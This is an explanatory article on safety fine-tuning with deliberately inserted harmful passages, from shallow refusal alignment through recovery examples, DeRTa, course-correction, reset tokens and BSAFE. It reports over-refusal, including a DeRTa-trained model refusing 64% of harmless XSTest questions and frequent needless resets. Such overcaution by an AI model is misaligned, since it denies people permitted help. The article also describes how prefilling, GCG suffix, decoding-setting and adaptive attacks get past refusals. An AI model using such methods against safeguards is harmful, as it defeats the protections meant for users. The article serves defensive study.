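# Safety fine-tuning data made by injecting violations into safe text

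## How refusal training works and why it can stop at the first words

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches the model to turn down harmful requests and to keep harmful material out of its answers. For most of its short history it has relied on one kind of example: a harmful request with a refusal beside it. A newer kind starts from a good answer to an ordinary question. The makers of the data insert an unsafe passage into that answer, an "injected violation", and train the model to notice the passage, take it back and carry on from the last point at which the answer was still sound. Suppose someone asks what makes a good leader. The answer runs well for three sentences, then comes a sentence claiming that women are too emotional for senior posts, and the rest of the example has the model retract that sentence and return to the subject. (Injected violations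 have nothing to do with prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads.)

People write mistakes into training data on purpose because ordinary refusal training has a weakness, which researchers described in 2024. Understanding that weakness requires a rough idea of how the training works.

### From predicting words to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model predicts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single predictions,

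p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where the upright bar means "given". Nothing in this loop goes backwards. Once a token is in the text, every later prediction depends on it, whether or not it was a good choice.

Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues a prompt rather than answering it. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

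Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into something that answers. Developers collect example inputs, each with the output the model should produce, and adjust the model's parameters to make those outputs more probable. For an input x and an answer y, training lowers the cross-entropy loss

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Each token of the answer adds separately to the loss. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one to which it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training pushes up the score of the right token with a strength equal to one minus its probability, so it has a large effect on tokens the model would have got wrong and little effect on those it would have written anyway.

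The sum runs over the answer only. The model still reads the user's question, but the question's tokens contribute nothing to the loss. This is called loss masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to respond to questions, and that a loss on the question would waste the signal and could lead the model to memorise prompts. Developers can mask any other stretch of text too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, insists on masking whatever a search engine or other tool has inserted into the model's transcript, because training would otherwise teach the model to produce text it had no control over. Similarly, if a safety example contains a harmful passage and nobody masks it, training teaches the model to write that passage.

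SFT only ever presents text to imitate. Preference training adds text to avoid. Its simplest common form is the method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, DPO for short. Each example has one prompt and two answers, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Write g(y) for the logarithm of p(y | x) divided by the reference model's probability for the same answer, which measures how much more probable training has made that answer. The loss is then

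L = − log σ( β · [g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and a larger β holds the model closer to the reference. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens. In safety work the preferred answer is typically a refusal and the rejected one complies. Lambert points out an oddity here: training often lowers the probability of both answers and merely lowers the rejected one by more, and nobody knows very well what the model becomes likelier to write instead.

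In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. When the scores come from a second model trained on human comparisons, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DPO uses such comparisons without the second model. Alibaba's Qwen team applied reinforcement learning to safety in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). To make their training data, they had Qwen3-4B, a small model, write eight answers to each of a large set of harmful prompts. An important limit of reinforcement learning is that it can reward or penalize only text that the model writes.

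### Who writes the refusals

People wrote the early examples. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) recounts that OpenAI hired about 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote demonstrations of good behaviour for some 13,000 prompts. Most of the examples such labellers write are for ordinary requests. Refusal data are the examples that pair a harmful prompt with an answer that declines it or redirects it to something safe.

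Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a fuller method. The developers gathered safe demonstrations and adversarial prompts, which are meant to provoke bad answers, and included both in SFT. They trained a separate reward model for safety and used it in reinforcement learning. They also had the model write safer answers by putting a short instruction to be safe and responsible before the prompt, then trained it on those answers without the instruction, which made it cautious by default. The developers used the safety reward model to choose which examples should get this last step.

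Models now write much of the training data. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release, a human-written set of about 10,000 examples could be the best available, whereas large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. Model-written safe answers can also do more than refuse. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes Aegis2, a dataset for guard models (classifiers that check other models' text). Its makers added 5,200 safe answers from Google's Gemma-2-27B, many of which offer other help, explain the possible harm or move the conversation to a safer topic.

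This sort of training works well on plain harmful requests. OLMo 3 is a useful case because its developers release the model from each stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench, a test made of requests a model should decline. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, the instruction-following version after SFT to 3.0%, and the final version after reinforcement learning to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. The large drop came with SFT on both benchmarks. The rates rose afterwards, but the stages differ in their data as well as their method, so the rise is poor evidence against preference training or reinforcement learning as such.

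In all these data, the answer the model learns from is safe from its first token to its last, however harmful the request.

### Safety a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety alignment shallow when it mainly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, enough to produce a basic refusal, and leaves later predictions much as they were in the base model. "Alignment" here means all the SFT and preference training used to make a model safe.

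The main test set was HEx-PHI, which has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so the figures leave out milder failures. The share of harmful answers is called the harmfulness rate, or the attack success rate when someone is attacking the model.

Most of the refusals began with one of a few stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's small chat model of 2023, opened 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A Gemma chat model from Google opened 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". To test whether these phrases were just a harmless habit of style, Qi and colleagues used base models, which had no safety training. They placed a refusal phrase at the start of the answer and let the base model continue.

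| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's response with the right five words made it almost as safe as the aligned Llama model and slightly safer than the aligned Gemma model, which gave harmful responses to 0% and 2.1% of the same requests, respectively. Text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model has already learned that pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by raising the probability of a few opening words and leaving everything after them unchanged.

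Whether training really takes that route is a separate matter, and for this Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models token by token. They obtained a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards. Then they gave both models the same request and the same first tokens of the harmful answer, and looked at how each would continue. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

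D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ),

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary, P the aligned model's prediction and Q the base model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. To get a feel for the scale, imagine a vocabulary of two tokens: a 90/10 split against a 10/90 split gives about 1.76, and 60/40 against 50/50 gives about 0.02.

For both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence between the aligned and base models' predictions was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. At the start of the answer, only the aligned model was heading toward a refusal. A little way into the harmful text, its predictions had moved much closer to the base model's.

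The arithmetic of a product shows how a model like this can look safe. The probability of a harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues consider, training pushes the first factor to 0 while the second stays at 1. The model then never gives the harmful answer when it writes the reply from the start, but always completes it if the first token is supplied. A tester who only asks questions and reads the replies cannot tell this model from one that stays safe even when given that token.

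### Getting past the opening

A direct way to test whether safety depends on the first words is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer so that it must continue from there. Anyone running an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can do this, and by 2024 Anthropic also offered prefilling to help users steer Claude's answers. Qi and colleagues prefilled aligned models' answers with increasing numbers of tokens from harmful answers they had collected. The attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. Most of the increase came within the first five tokens, which is about what one would expect if safety depended on how the answer began.

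Two other kinds of attack affect the opening less directly. Suffix-optimisation attacks, of which GCG is the standard example, search automatically for a string that makes an agreeable opening more probable when added to the request. Decoding-parameter attacks vary the settings that control how randomly tokens are picked, and sample repeatedly until the model answers without its usual refusal. On HEx-PHI, the suffix attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat in 36.5% of cases and the decoding attack in 54.9%. Shallow alignment explains both results, though more loosely than it explains prefilling, because either attack could be affecting other things besides the first few words.

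These figures are from 2024, for small models that developers have long since replaced, but the weakness persists. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and found all of them vulnerable to prefilling, though some reasoning models resisted generic versions better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also treats shallowness as the normal condition of aligned models, but it presents a counterexample built for the paper, a model trained to assess the situation before committing to a reply. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions of that model spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The position of the divergence that Qi and colleagues measured therefore depends on how developers train the model.

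Some researchers have looked for the same narrowness in the network's components rather than in the positions of words in an answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) collects several such findings, including that about 50 attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) carry the safety behaviour of Llama models, and that as few as 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect on it. These results are consistent with the diagnosis but are a separate claim, because a behaviour could depend on few components and still operate at every position in an answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and settings, and that finding a localised refusal mechanism doesn't mean safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

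### Why the lesson stays at the start

The data is part of the explanation. People who write demonstrations don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so SFT data contains no such examples. Reinforcement learning does little to fill this gap, even though the model produces its own text, because once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. Qi and colleagues make both points, which together suggest that switching training methods alone won't solve the problem.

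The training loss includes every token of a refusal, and refusals can be long (Qi and colleagues quote one of 325 tokens). Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that most of those tokens teach the model very little. After "I cannot fulfill", the base model can already guess how the sentence continues. The correction for a token shrinks as its probability approaches one, so the model learns mostly from the few words that begin the refusal, which the base model didn't expect.

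They state this as a theorem. Suppose that beyond some position in the answer, the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε. Then the gradient of its prediction there, meaning how much a small change in the parameters would alter that prediction, is at most C·√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the parameters can affect the model's raw scores. If the training steps are small enough, the late predictions stay close to the base model's, and the same argument applies at each step. The theorem holds for both SFT and DPO.

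The assumption is the weakest part of the argument. When Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in two Llama base models, they rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off well short of certainty. The researchers note that a probability of around 0.5 is already high for open-ended text and call their measurement a soft version of the assumption. At 0.5, however, the bound is C, which guarantees no suppression. The theorem makes the direction of the effect plausible but gives little indication of its size.

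*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, based on token position alone. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only its own term. On this view, SFT, RLHF and DPO all produce this imbalance, whatever the text.

The two accounts have different consequences for data design. If predictability is the cause, a late token that the model doesn't expect should still teach it something, and an answer with a sudden turn in the middle could extend the effect of training past the first words, whereas if position is the cause, late tokens will tend to teach the model little even when they are surprising. To study how fine-tuning removes safety, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The loss and the gradients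 were largest on the first few tokens, and six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. That fits the predictability account, because the new data differed most from the model's usual answers at the opening. But the opening is also the earliest position, so the experiment can't separate the two accounts.

Training on more refusals of the usual kind doesn't seem to help much. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further SFT on ordinary pairs of harmful request and refusal, mixed with harmless data to preserve its general ability, and then prefilled its answers with 25 to 100 harmful tokens. The model still produced harmful output in 75% to 84% of cases. It did about as badly when the harmful words came partway through an answer that had begun as a proper refusal. The training pairs included no examples of a model leaving a harmful passage once it was in one.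 In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed adding such examples to the data, in the form of refusals that follow a harmful opening.

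## 2024: training on harmful openings followed by a refusal

Planting errors in training data risks teaching the model to make them, and two projects outside safety show how serious that risk is. Both worked mostly with arithmetic, where a program can plant errors at known positions.

### Deleting a wrong token

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) analyses how mistakes affect a language model that can't delete tokens it has already generated. Suppose the model has a probability ε of picking a wrong token at each step. The chance that n tokens contain no mistake is then (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 37% when ε = 0.01 and n = 100. After the first mistake, the model is continuing a text unlike those it learned from. One error tends to lead to more, because the usual loss only scores predictions that follow correct text and so places almost no constraint on what the model does after a mistake.

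Cundy and Ermon's remedy was a backspace token, which deletes the token before it. Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so they used a program to insert a random token followed by a backspace at random places in the training text. The text then continued as before. The training target at each of these places remained the correct next token, so the model learned to delete the random token but not to write it.

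They also changed the loss to SequenceMatch, which compares text from the dataset with text the model writes during training, and heavily penalizes the model for drifting into sequences the dataset would hardly ever contain. The model therefore trains on its own mistakes (on-policy errors) as well as the planted ones.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 questions about adding and subtracting in different number bases. The planted errors were either random tokens from the whole vocabulary or plausible digits for the base. With the ordinary loss, only the plausible digits raised accuracy, but with the SequenceMatch loss, both kinds of error helped. Without planted errors, the SequenceMatch loss gained little because the training data contained no examples of a backspace in use. When given four solutions containing wrong digits, the best model deleted the wrong digits in all four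 and reached the right answer in three.

The test had only 200 questions and two training runs per condition, so small differences mean little. An experiment on web text gave similar results, though. It used MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text. With the ordinary loss, the score was 0.84 with the backspace and 0.85 without it. With the SequenceMatch loss, it was 0.91.

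### Wrong steps in school maths

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, planted whole steps instead of single tokens. A program generated their word problems with correct solutions, in which each step computes one quantity from quantities already known. The most common mistake models make on such problems is to start on a quantity before they have what they need to compute it. The program planted this mistake with probability p at the start of each step. It named a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, added a special token called BACK, and started the step again.

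Ye and colleagues used these solutions for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. With p = 0.5, accuracy on the hardest problems in one of their sets rose from 78% to 94%. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one with errors in its data trained on fewer problems.

Masking the errors made almost no difference to accuracy. Averaged over all the tests, accuracy at p = 0.5 was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it, compared with 91.8% for a model trained only on correct solutions. At p = 0.2, the model made few errors even without masking, and used BACK fewer than 0.3 times per problem. At each step, four out of five continuations in the training data were still correct and the rest were spread over many different mistakes, so a program that always picks the most likely token will rarely pick a mistake. At p = 0.5, the model retracted two to four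 steps per problem, and masking reduced this.

That is less reassuring for safety, because a harmful passage may do damage before the model retracts it, while a wrong step followed by BACK only wastes a few tokens. People also often sample from chat models with some randomness, so an unlikely passage will sometimes appear.

Ye and colleagues also found that noticing an error and correcting it are different skills. They added a small classifier to a model trained only on correct solutions. The classifier predicted from the model's internal state, with 99% accuracy, whether a quantity was ready to compute. Using it to make the model go back and try again raised accuracy on one hard test only from 78% to 80%, while pretraining with planted errors raised it to 95%.

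Light fine-tuning didn't teach the model to correct its errors either. Ye and colleagues tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With p = 0.2, the fine-tuned models averaged between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the number of added weights and on masking. The model had scored 91.8% before any fine-tuning, and pretraining on the same kind of data gave 96.2%. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as many tokens as pretraining. They concluded that planted errors belong in the pretraining data.

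They also tried a kind of error that is easier to make and closer to what a safety team could produce in bulk. The program named a quantity from a later step of the correct solution and put BACK after it, without checking whether the step was premature, so some of these "errors" were good steps. At p = 0.1 the average was 95.5%, slightly better than the 94.9% from genuine errors at the same rate. At p = 0.5 it fell to 74.6%, far below training with no errors at all. Crude errors helped at the low rate, but often seeing good steps retracted seems to mislead the model.

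### Safety recovery examples

The finding about LoRA may matter less for the safety recipes of 2024, even though nearly all safety training is fine-tuning, because their task is easier than the maths one. A model that has started to write an insult has to recognize that something is wrong, which Ye and colleagues found easy, and then produce a refusal, which a safety-trained model can already do. It doesn't have to find the right way to continue, as it would in maths. This may be why Qi and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples.

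Each "safety recovery example" is built from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The training text consists of the request, the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and then the refusal. For a request to mock a colleague's accent, the answer might begin "Here is a message that will make her" and continue, with no transition, "I cannot fulfill your request."

Qi and colleagues point out that such text isn't coherent, which is another reason why neither labellers nor models produce it and someone has to construct it. It is also rare in web text. Ye and colleagues remark that, with written mistakes in general, people who notice an error in an article delete it before anyone else reads it.

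The loss is

L = α · E[ −log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log p(y′ | x′) ],

where E stands for an average over the examples. The loss masks the harmful tokens, which appear only to the right of the bar. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random whole number from 1 to 100. The second term covers harmless requests x′ from a public instruction set, Alpaca, and the answers y′ are the ones the model itself gave before this training. Its purpose is to keep the model's ordinary behaviour where it was. The weight α was 0.2, and the safety part contained just 256 triplets.

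Qi and colleagues would have liked to use these examples from the start of safety training, but Meta hadn't released its training pipeline. They fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat instead. These were the attack success rates before and after:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
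| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Decoding settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefilling results are the most striking, but they are less surprising than the others because the training covered almost exactly this situation. It used harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, and the test used openings of at most 40. The other two attacks were not in the training data, so the improvement against them is better evidence that the model had learned something general. The suffix attack still succeeded in almost a fifth of cases.

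The training made the model slightly less helpful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new model lost less safety than the original when the researchers later fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make it unsafe.

Qi and colleagues compared the new model only with the original, not with one trained on 256 more ordinary refusals. In a later experiment by Lyu and colleagues, prefilling attacks still succeeded at least three times in four after training on more ordinary refusals. That result partly makes up for the missing comparison, and it seems likely that the harmful openings caused the improvement.

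The experiment is also evidence about why ordinary safety training stays shallow. Training on refusals that start dozens of tokens into an answer sharply raised the KL divergence from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. If models learned little from late tokens simply because they come late, this training should have had little effect. Position may still matter somewhat, but a model can clearly learn from an unexpected turn late in the text.

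### Asking for "sorry" at every position

A month after Qi and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2024) described the same weakness in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, focusing on the fine-tuning data. They ran 800 attack queries against Llama-3-8B-Instruct and looked for refusal words in the answers. These words appeared within the first five tokens in 478 answers and later in only 2. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the counts were 441 and 2. They called this pattern a refusal position bias.

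They wanted late refusals not only because of prefilling but also because a model that must refuse at once has to judge from the request alone, which may not contain enough information. In CodeAttack, which disguises a harmful request as a programming task, the harm becomes clear only as the model writes its answer.

Their method, decoupled refusal training or DeRTa, has a loss with two terms:

L = − log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ₋₁) − Σₜ log p("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁),

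averaged over the examples. The first term is much like a safety recovery example, except that the cut can fall anywhere in the harmful answer. The second asks the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position in that answer. A harmful answer of 200 tokens gives one transition to a refusal under the first term and 200 under the second. Neither term rewards the model for writing the harmful tokens.

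Yuan and colleagues took 3,000 harmful instructions from a public collection. The safe answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the harmful ones came from a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. They added 60,000 ordinary examples to keep the models useful. They then trained Llama and Mistral models that had no instruction tuning on this data, attacked them in six ways, and judged the answers by hand.

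On Llama-3-70B, the average attack success rate was 70.6% after ordinary safety training and 8.8% after DeRTa. Training separate models with each term shows where the improvement came from. In the table, "prompt-only" attacks, unlike white-box attacks, need no access to the model's internals.

| Training of Llama-3-70B | Four prompt-only attacks, average | Two white-box attacks, average | CodeAttack |
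|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 63.6% | 84.5% | 86.0% |
| With harmful openings | 55.8% | 30.5% | 88.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 17.6% | 8.5% | 28.0% |
| With both | 11.8% | 3.0% | 21.5% |

Training on harmful openings alone helped a great deal against the white-box attacks but did not help against CodeAttack. The success rate of one white-box attack, which gets the model to treat the request as a text to continue, fell from 95.0% to 25.0%. Yuan and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on the same safe and harmful answers, and it did no better than ordinary training against CodeAttack. The improvement against CodeAttack therefore came from repeating the turn to a refusal at every position, not merely from including harmful answers in the data.

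To test whether the model gives part of a harmful answer before refusing, the researchers counted any harmful step or piece of information as a failure, even when a refusal followed. The results changed little, because the model nearly always refused before it reached the harmful part.

DeRTa also increased over-refusal. XSTest, a set of questions for detecting this problem, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program. The ordinary model wrongly refused 18.8% of the time and the DeRTa model 64.0%. The average score on three standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness barely changed, from 81.9 to 81.4, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

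Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data lowered wrongful refusals to 18.0%, but the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The test used the remaining questions from the same set, so the repair may look better than it would on other kinds of borderline questions. The harmful answers had taught the model to say "sorry" almost anywhere, and the result suggests that the original data had too few examples of requests that contained alarming words but didn't call for a refusal.

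### Preferring a timely correction

The methods so far train the model to imitate a recovery. *Course-Correction* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) instead uses preference data to teach a model to steer away from harmful content without a user or a filter intervening.

An automated pipeline produced 750,000 preference pairs meant to teach timely correction. Timeliness is a matter of degree, which is hard to convey with a single demonstration. A model that corrects itself after one harmful sentence does better than one that takes five, even though both recover.

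Xu and colleagues tested models by presenting the beginning of a harmful answer as the model's own words and checking whether the model changed course. They reported that training Llama2-Chat 7B and Qwen2 7B on the pairs improved course-correction and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) without reducing general performance.

The dataset has nearly 3,000 times as many examples as Qi and colleagues' set of triplets. Both groups used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model but tested it differently, so a developer can't tell from their results how much the extra data helps.

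### Throwing the answer away

A course-correction leaves the harmful words in the answer. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gave the model a way to withdraw them by writing a special token, RESET. The software removes everything before the token from the answer, and the user receives only what follows. The removed text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid similar content.

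This is much less precise than Cundy and Ermon's backspace because the model can't choose how much to delete. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the model would reset at most once per answer. They accepted these limits because they could then use standard SFT and DPO without a special loss.

Preference datasets already contain the raw material, since they often pair a safe answer y⁺ with an unsafe answer y⁻, and SFT normally throws the unsafe one away. Zhang and colleagues cut y⁻ at random places until Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, judged the resulting opening unsafe. If the cut comes too early, the opening contains no sign of trouble, and if it comes too late, the model learns to waste tokens before resetting. Write u for the chosen opening. The SFT loss is

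L = − log p(RESET, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x),

averaged over the examples. As in the recovery examples, the unsafe opening is context only. The second term teaches the model to give the safe answer directly.

The DPO stage then teaches when to reset and when not to, with two kinds of pair:

- u, RESET, y⁺ is better than y⁻.
- y⁺ is better than s, RESET, y⁻, where s is an opening of the safe answer.

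In the first kind, the preferred and rejected answers begin with the same unsafe text, u. This is less risky than it looks because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the probability of u cancels. Training therefore compares what follows u, which is a reset in the preferred answer and more harm in the rejected one.

The second kind of pair is less precise because the rejected answer resets without cause and then turns unsafe. A model could learn to avoid the unsafe ending and still reset more often than it should. Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative in which a safe answer follows the needless reset, but they didn't try it.

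### What the resets changed

The training set had only 12,260 pairs for general usefulness and 1,367 for safety. In early trials, an even split had made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer. Zhang and colleagues started from base models because the chat versions had already received safety training on data that outsiders can't inspect. For comparison, they also trained models on the same data without resets. They tested every model on 1,033 harmful prompts, generating each response by always picking the most likely next token.

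| Training | Gemma-2-2B, unsafe answers | Gemma-2-2B, resets | Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers | Llama-3-8B, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.6% | – | 5.3% | – |
| SFT with resets | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| SFT and DPO | 10.8% | – | 5.2% | – |
| SFT and DPO with resets | 6.1% | 60.6% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

After SFT alone, the models had seen how to reset but almost never did it, and their safety barely improved. DPO without resets did not improve safety either. Only the combination of SFT and DPO with resets worked, reducing the number of unsafe answers from Llama from about 54 to about 15. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 6.68 to 7.12, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

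It is unclear why SFT failed here when it had worked for Qi and colleagues. They had started from a chat model that already refused almost every harmful request, so the examples only had to extend refusal to new positions. Zhang and colleagues started from base models and introduced a token the models had not been trained on. The choice of base models can't fully explain the failure, because in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, SFT on harmful openings gave some protection to models without instruction tuning. The new token and the small amount of safety data are both plausible causes, but these experiments don't separate them.

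Many of Llama's resets must also have been false alarms, with little to retract. Llama reset on half the prompts, but without resets it answered only about one in twenty unsafely. Outside the safety tests, the models almost never reset.

Llama Guard 2 also filtered the safety data, chose the unsafe openings and graded the answers. If it misses some kind of harm, the training would not address that harm and the evaluation would not count it. The comparison between models is still informative, because the same classifier filtered the data and graded the answers for all of them, but the absolute rates should be read with some caution.

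The gap widened when the software sampled tokens more randomly, as chat services often do. Llama's unsafe answers rose from 5.2% to 14.4% without resets and from 1.5% to 2.8% with them. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt, at least one was unsafe for 66% of prompts without resets and 16% with them. Resets should help in these cases because they let the model start over after an unlucky sample.

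### Resets under attack, and their cost

For the attacks, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could study the model's weights but had to get answers through a provider's service, and could not type RESET or suppress it. This matters because someone who runs the model privately can read the text that the service would have discarded.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Success without resets | Success with resets | Answers with a reset |
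|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| GCG suffix | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Adaptive attack | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

Resets were again most effective against prefilling, which is again the attack that most resembles the training data. The adaptive attack, which Zhang and colleagues designed both to elicit harm and to prevent resets, did only slightly better than the standard suffix attack. On the smaller Gemma model, resets reduced the success rate of prefilling from 50.4% to 11.6% and that of the adaptive attack from 82.0% to 27.5%.

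AutoDAN, which automatically rewrites hand-made jailbreak prompts into long, fluent ones, still succeeded against Llama in 37.0% of cases and against Gemma in 60.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its prompts look unlike anything in the training data, which fits Gemma's low reset rate of 23.5%.

Llama failed differently. It reset in 84.5% of cases. Even if all the answers in the other 15.5% were unsafe, at least another 21.5% of all cases must have ended in an unsafe answer after a reset. Zhang and colleagues had found that answers after a reset were almost always safe in the ordinary safety tests. This was not true under AutoDAN, perhaps because a reset discards the answer but leaves the attacker's prompt in place. A service could avoid this by showing a fixed refusal whenever the model resets, an option that Zhang and colleagues mention, but users would then get no useful answer after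 a false alarm.

Resets also slow responses. On the harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word that wasn't discarded, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. The slowdown was negligible on ordinary requests. A provider can make resets rarer by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of the RESET token. Subtracting 5 recovered most of the lost speed with similar safety, while subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

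### Nothing worth keeping

All of these methods start from a request the model should have refused, so the answer was bad from the beginning and there was no reason to keep any of it. In the recovery examples and in DeRTa, a refusal cuts the answer off. In course-correction, the model turns away from what it was writing. With a reset, it discards the answer and starts over.

The answer about leadership has one sexist sentence after three good ones. A refusal would be wrong because the question was harmless. A reset would remove the stereotype, but also the three good sentences. To repair such an answer, the model has to find where the problem starts and go back only to that point, and none of the 2024 methods trained it to do that.

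## Early 2025: correcting a harmful passage inside a useful answer

In *BSAFE* (short for "backtracking for safety"), Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) from Google and Virginia Tech trained models to go back only to the start of a harmful passage, replace it and continue the answer.

### Refusing and editing

A request for harmful information calls for a refusal. Sel and colleagues were more interested in violations that the user never asked for, such as a single offensive comment in pages of correct code, where it is better to edit the answer than to refuse.

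A service could run a filter on the finished answer and start over if the filter flags it, but it would then have to generate the whole answer twice.

Later that year, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) described a related approach. Training penalizes the model based on the severity of harm in its output rather than the intent behind the request. The penalty applies to the whole answer, whereas BSAFE repairs part of it.

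Editing is harder to learn than refusing, because the model also has to replace the harmful passage with text that fits. This may be why Sel and colleagues made 128,000 examples, 500 times as many as Qi and colleagues used to teach late refusals.

### One model writes the answer, the violation and the correction

Google's Gemma 2 27B wrote all 128,000 question-answer pairs. Each prompt specified a topic, a kind of violation, the number of harmful sentences and a severity, for example "Personality, sexism, 1 sentence, minor". The model had to invent a question that wasn't obviously harmful and begin a normal answer. It then added the harmful sentences in the same style, corrected them immediately, and usually continued the answer. It put markers around the harmful sentences and the corrections so that a program could turn the text into training examples without human labelling.

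The violations could be very mild. One of the two worked examples in the prompt asks how a good leader operates. After a neutral description comes the sentence "He is smart and confident", and the correction changes "He is" to "They are". The other is about Lunar New Year. It puts the less traditional celebrations in the Philippines down to a relaxed attitude to ritual, and the correction speaks of a mix of traditional and modern elements. (The correction is also ungrammatical, which isn't ideal in a text the model is supposed to imitate.)

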